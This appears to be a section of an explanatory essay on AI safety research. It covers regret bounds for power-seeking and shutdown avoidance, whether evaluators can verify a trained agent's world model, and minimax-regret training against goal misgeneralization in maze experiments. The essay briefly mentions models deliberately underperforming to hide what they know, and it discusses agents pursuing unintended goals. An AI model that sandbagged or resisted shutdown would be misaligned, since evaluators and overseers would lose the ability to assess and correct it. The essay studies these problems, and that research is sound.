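Low regret alone doesn't imply power-seeking. Suppose Pac-Man has three possible outcomes, one of which is being killed by the ghost, and they are worth 1, 0.99 and 0.98 in some order. A Pac-Man that always runs into the ghost gets at most 0.02 less than the best outcome, so its regret is low for all six orders. But an optimal Pac-Man would survive in four of them.

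With the original values of 10, 5 and 0, dying gives a regret of at least 5 whenever a fruit is best. If Pac-Man always makes a definite choice and its regret is at most 4, it must survive in the same four cases as an optimal agent. The theorem therefore also holds for low-regret agents when the outcomes' values differ by more than the permitted regret.

Small differences in value can also add up. Suppose Pac-Man receives the value of its outcome again at every step for a million steps, and the possible outcomes have values of 1, 0.99 and 0.98. Whenever a fruit is best, choosing the ghost loses at least 10,000 in total value. As with the off switch, a total regret of at most 1,000 then limits the probability of choosing the ghost to 10%. But death is a trap, so a Pac-Man that doesn't know the values can't guarantee such low regret without help.

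The gap between optimal and nearly optimal agents is good for safety because a nearly optimal agent could do its job well and still let people switch it off. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) examines how fragile this behaviour is in an agent that already has it.

Turner and colleagues now warn against applying their original theorem directly to trained networks. After *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* was accepted in 2021, they updated it to say that optimal policies can differ fundamentally from learned ones. Turner has also argued that reward changes a network during training but does not necessarily become the network's goal. *The Veto Variable* (2026) applies this caution to the later theorems too, and calls it an open empirical question whether the most advanced trained systems represent shutdown as a cost.

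### Can anyone show that a trained model meets the condition?

The world-model theorem assumes nothing about a network's internal goals, but its condition on performance is demanding. The proof uses about n · A · S² either-or goals to recover a whole environment, where S is the number of states, A is the number of actions and n is the number of attempts per goal. For the experiment's 20 states and 5 actions, 250 attempts per goal would mean about 500,000 goals. With a million states, 10 actions and only 25 attempts per goal, the number is 2.5 × 10¹⁴.

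Evaluators could check the condition by running the agent on each goal many times. They wouldn't need to know the best possible chance of success, because an agent that succeeds at least half the time has a failure rate of at most 0.5. But each run includes up to 250 attempts at the same transition, so they could count how often that transition happens and wouldn't need the theorem. Looking only at the agent's first action is much quicker, but they would have to assume that the agent is competent.

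Lu and colleagues reduce the burden by certifying one transition at a time, so an agent's failures elsewhere don't matter. However, their procedure requires the true transition probability as an input, which limits it to environments that evaluators already understand.

Most real environments also violate the assumption that the agent can see the whole state. Cifuentes's version of the theorem allows hidden states, but only for goals that refer to them, so an agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, the agent may not need to know anything about the hidden states. In the extreme case, an agent that always sees the same thing can be optimal without knowing how its environment works.

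Nayebi shows that simple bets don't fully reveal what an agent in a partly hidden environment can predict, because the agent makes the same bet on an event whether its probability is 60% or 90%. Evaluators can find the probability by offering the agent a choice between betting on the event and entering lotteries with different odds. Nayebi also proves that a low-regret agent's memory must distinguish two histories if they look the same at the last step but call for opposite, confident bets. This result applies only to distinctions that the tests cover.

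A model that deliberately holds back on some tasks may make choices that hide what it knows. Richens and colleagues note that poor planning can also hide an agent's knowledge, so their method may underestimate it.

Evaluators can still use the theorem to show that an agent doesn't meet the condition. Suppose they build a simulated environment in which one transition has a probability of 0.5, and the agent's choices on goals of depth 501 imply a probability of 0.6. An error of 0.1 at this depth means the agent has a failure rate of at least 90% on some goal. An accurate estimate would not prove that the agent meets the condition, because a robot can press the right button and then fail to push the door.

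## Does training for low regret stop a network from learning the wrong goal?

A network can score well in training while pursuing a goal that nobody intended. Suppose a simulated mouse is rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese, and the cheese is in the top-left corner of nearly every training maze. Going to the corner then earns almost as much reward as going to the cheese. A mouse that has learned to go to the corner can still navigate a new maze where the cheese is elsewhere, but it walks past the cheese. Researchers call it goal misgeneralization when an agent remains capable in new situations but pursues the wrong goal.

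Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, propose training the mouse on the mazes where its regret is highest. Regret here is measured on each maze for the policy the mouse has learned, and doesn't include the reward it lost while learning.

### A good average can hide the wrong goal

The usual training method, domain randomization, draws mazes at random from a fixed distribution and trains the network to maximize its average reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a maze "distinguishing" if a policy can pursue the wrong goal perfectly in it while doing badly on the right one. They assume that training ends slightly below the highest possible average. Their first theorem shows that if the share of distinguishing mazes is no larger than this shortfall, some policy that fully pursues the wrong goal still counts as nearly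 optimal.

For example, suppose the total reward in a maze is between 0 and 1, the cheese is away from the corner in 0.1% of training mazes, and training gets the average reward within 0.01 of the best possible. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses nothing in 99.9% of training mazes and at most 1 in each of the others, so its average loss is at most 0.001, a tenth of the permitted error. If the cheese is away from the corner in 90% of the mazes it meets after training, and it loses 0.8 each time it misses the cheese, its average loss rises to 0.72.

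The theorem shows that such a policy is possible, but not that training will find it. That also depends on what the network learns most easily.

### Minimizing the largest regret

The alternative objective is minimax expected regret, which means finding the policy whose largest regret in any maze is as low as possible. An adversary in the training program looks for the mazes where the mouse's regret is highest, and the mouse trains on those. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary chooses mazes with the cheese away from the corner. The regret loss for language models similarly gives more weight to cases with high regret.

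The second theorem states that if a policy's largest regret is within ε of the lowest possible value, the policy is within ε of optimal for any distribution of mazes it might meet later, as long as the adversary could have chosen those mazes. The proof takes only a few steps:

1. The mouse sees the whole maze, so a single policy can do the best thing in every maze.
2. That policy has no regret anywhere, so the lowest possible value of the largest regret is zero.
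3. A policy within ε of this value has a regret of at most ε in every maze, and therefore also on average.

If ε is 0.01, the mouse loses at most 0.01 on average, however often the cheese is away from the corner. In any maze where the mouse loses 0.8 by missing the cheese, it can miss the cheese at most 1.25% of the time.

The theorem is easy to prove because its assumption is strong. In the example, the mouse that always goes to the corner has an average regret of only 0.0008 in training, but its largest regret is 0.8. Getting within 0.01 of the optimum is therefore much harder under the new objective, and the theorem doesn't show that training can do it. Byrnes's objection applies here too, since researchers would have to prevent the network from learning the wrong goal before they could prove that its largest regret is low.

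The adversary may also fail to find the mazes with the highest regret. If the regret on the mazes it chooses is always within η of the maximum, the limit on the loss becomes ε + η. If the adversary never moves the cheese from the corner, the corner-seeking mouse has no regret on the mazes it chooses, so η is at least 0.8 and the limit is almost useless.

An adversary that minimized reward would fail for another reason. It could choose mazes where walls surround the cheese. Every policy earns nothing in such a maze, so the mouse can't learn from it. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this, in most of their training setups about 80% of the stored mazes were impossible, and the mice did badly even in ordinary mazes. An impossible maze has zero regret, so an adversary that maximizes regret gains nothing by choosing it.

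### Cheese, dishes, keys and chests

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea on three tasks in 13 × 13 mazes:

- In Cheese in the Corner, the wrong goal is to go to the corner.
- In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese is on a dish in ordinary mazes and away from it in distinguishing ones. The wrong goal is to go to the dish.
- In Keys and Chests, the mouse earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. Ordinary mazes have 3 keys and 10 chests, so it makes sense to collect every key. Distinguishing mazes have 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that values keys for their own sake wastes time.

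The share of distinguishing mazes ranged from one in 100,000 to one in 10, with additional tests at zero and 100%.

The study compared domain randomization with two methods that use regret. Robust prioritized level replay (PLR) generates random mazes, stores those with the highest regret and trains the mouse on them. ACCEL also edits copies of stored mazes, for example by moving walls. In the main experiments, its edits could not turn an ordinary maze into a distinguishing one. Both methods used either the exact regret, which a program calculated by solving each maze, or an estimate. The estimate was the highest reward the mouse had earned in a maze minus its latest average reward there.

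With domain randomization, the mice learned the wrong goal in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests unless about 10% of training mazes were distinguishing. In Cheese on a Dish, about 1% was enough to prevent this. The mice that learned the wrong goal still did well in ordinary mazes and pursued that goal effectively in distinguishing ones.

In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods worked when 1% of mazes were distinguishing, and some worked with fewer. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three tasks at every share above zero. This is impressive because at a share of one in 100,000, only about 16 of the about 1.6 million random mazes drawn in a training run of 200 million steps are distinguishing. But ACCEL can fill its store with edited copies of the few it finds.

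The other regret-based methods failed when distinguishing mazes were too rare. PLR with estimated regret was the least robust of them overall, but in Keys and Chests, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomization. When the training distribution contained no distinguishing mazes, the regret-based methods had none to find, but a version of ACCEL that could move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests still succeeded.

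Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested trained mice on one maze with the cheese in 122 positions. Mice trained with some regret-based methods succeeded for most positions but failed for others. In these cases, training had not reached the optimum that the theorem assumes.

Longer training helped domain randomization only a little. In Cheese on a Dish, when 0.1% of mazes were distinguishing, the mice gradually stopped pursuing the dish after 200 million steps. At lower shares, domain randomization still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million.

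The results also depend on how the maze is presented to the network. In the main experiments, the mouse's input contained six copies of the dish's position and only one of the cheese's. With one copy of each, even domain randomization was fairly robust at low shares. The extra copies made it much more likely to fail but had little effect on the regret-based methods.

### Estimating regret when nobody knows the best policy

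The regret estimate used in the maze experiments works only if the mouse has at some point done nearly as well as possible. In a small maze, a mouse heading for the corner may stumble on the cheese, and one success is enough to reveal the regret. A mouse is less likely to collect keys and open chests efficiently by chance. If the best policy opens three chests but the mouse has only ever opened one, its estimated regret is zero even though its true regret is about 2.

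*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman et al., 2024) examined two standard estimates of regret in a simulated robot navigation task. MaxMC subtracts the reward the agent predicts from the highest reward it has earned. Positive value loss measures how much the agent's results exceed its predictions. Neither estimate reliably identified tasks that the agent could solve only some of the time. On average, agents trained with PLR and ACCEL already succeeded in 84% to 97% of attempts at the stored tasks. If a task is pass-or-fail and always solvable, a success rate of 97% means a regret of only 0.03.

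When Rutherford and colleagues used a nearly exact measure of regret on tasks they knew to be solvable, training worked well. This suggests that the problem lies in the estimates of regret, not the objective. Their method scores each task by p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate, instead of estimating regret. The score is highest when the agent succeeds half the time. But if a mouse never reaches the cheese in distinguishing mazes, p = 0 and those mazes score zero, the same as impossible ones. According to Abdel Sadek and colleagues, nobody had studied whether this kind of scoring prevents goal misgeneralization.

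In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) studied mazes with a key and a locked door. In a small share of them, the door blocks the only route, so the agent has to fetch the key first. PLR did extremely poorly here with either standard regret estimate, positive value loss or MaxMC. Positive value loss is high when the agent does better than it predicted, but on difficult mazes the agent tends to do worse. Difficult mazes also rarely produce the high reward that MaxMC needs.

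Mead and colleagues' alternative estimates regret from the agent's predictions of future reward. Suppose an agent in a deterministic maze earns 0.2 on average, but passes through a state from which it could expect to earn 0.9. A better policy could go straight to that state, so the agent's regret is at least 0.7. This estimate improved both PLR and ACCEL. However, the predictions may be too high in impossible mazes, so the method gives any maze the agent has never solved a score of zero. It could miss a distinguishing maze if the mouse never finds the cheese there.

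Other estimates have different weaknesses:

- PAIRED, which *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) introduced, trains a second agent and uses the difference between the two agents' rewards. If both have learned to go to the corner, the difference is zero.
- FARR trains a policy to solve each environment separately. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that with limited computation, more accurate estimates mean checking fewer environments.
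- *TRACED* (2025) adds a term for the agent's errors in predicting what happens next. This provably tightens the limit on the error of positive value loss, but part of the error remains.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues hope that more capable AI systems will also be better adversaries. But the search gets harder as environments grow. When Mead and colleagues enlarged their mazes from 13 × 13 to 21 × 21, PLR and ACCEL fell well behind a method that learns to build mazes as the agent explores them. That method took about four times as long to train.

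### When the agent can't see the whole maze

The second theorem's proof requires an agent that can tell which maze it is in. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows what can go wrong when an agent can't. The paper's agent sometimes has to turn left or right in a T-shaped corridor without knowing which side holds the reward, much like the agent facing two doors. The correct turn gives 1 and the wrong one −1, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is 1, which the agent achieves by choosing at random.

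The agent also trains in ordinary mazes, where success gives 0.9 and failure gives 0. Its regret there can't exceed 0.9, so the adversary keeps choosing the corridors, although the agent has nothing left to learn in them. A policy that fails in every ordinary maze can still have the lowest possible worst-case regret. Beukman and colleagues solve this by holding the agent's behaviour in the corridors fixed, minimizing the largest regret in the remaining mazes, and repeating the process until no mazes remain.

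### What the designers must provide

Designers don't have to know in advance which wrong goal a network might learn, but they must be able to generate the situations that distinguish it from the right one, and the reward must be correct in those situations. For instance, if an agent can tell a simulated off switch from a real one, good behaviour with the simulated switch doesn't limit its regret with the real one.

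An incorrect reward could make the adversary harmful. Suppose a bug gives the mouse a reward for plastic cheese in one maze out of 100,000. Under domain randomization, the mouse would rarely encounter the bug. But regret would be high whenever the mouse ignored the plastic, so an adversary would keep choosing that maze until the mouse learned to seek the plastic. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in rare situations, and suggest that future methods treat the goal as uncertain there.

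### Good behaviour and the intended goal

Even zero regret in every maze the adversary can generate doesn't show that the mouse has the intended goal. Suppose cheese is the only yellow object in those mazes. A mouse that seeks yellow objects would then behave perfectly in all of them. Its behavior would differ from that of a cheese-seeking mouse only in a maze with another yellow object, such as a lemon.

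Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied preferences that training leaves open in this way. They trained 108 agents in mazes that each contained a single object, such as a red cross, then tested them in mazes with two objects. The training reward did not determine which object an agent should prefer, but the agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young scored each object based on some of an agent's choices, and these scores predicted which object the agent would choose more often in about 90% of the other pairs.

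Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour. Most of the agents trained on one object and then on another, and they still valued features of the first after the second stage. When the two objects shared a feature, reversing the training order could change an agent's preferences considerably. An adversary that could put two objects in the same maze, with a reward for choosing the right one, could train the agents to have the intended preferences, but only for the colours and shapes it could generate.
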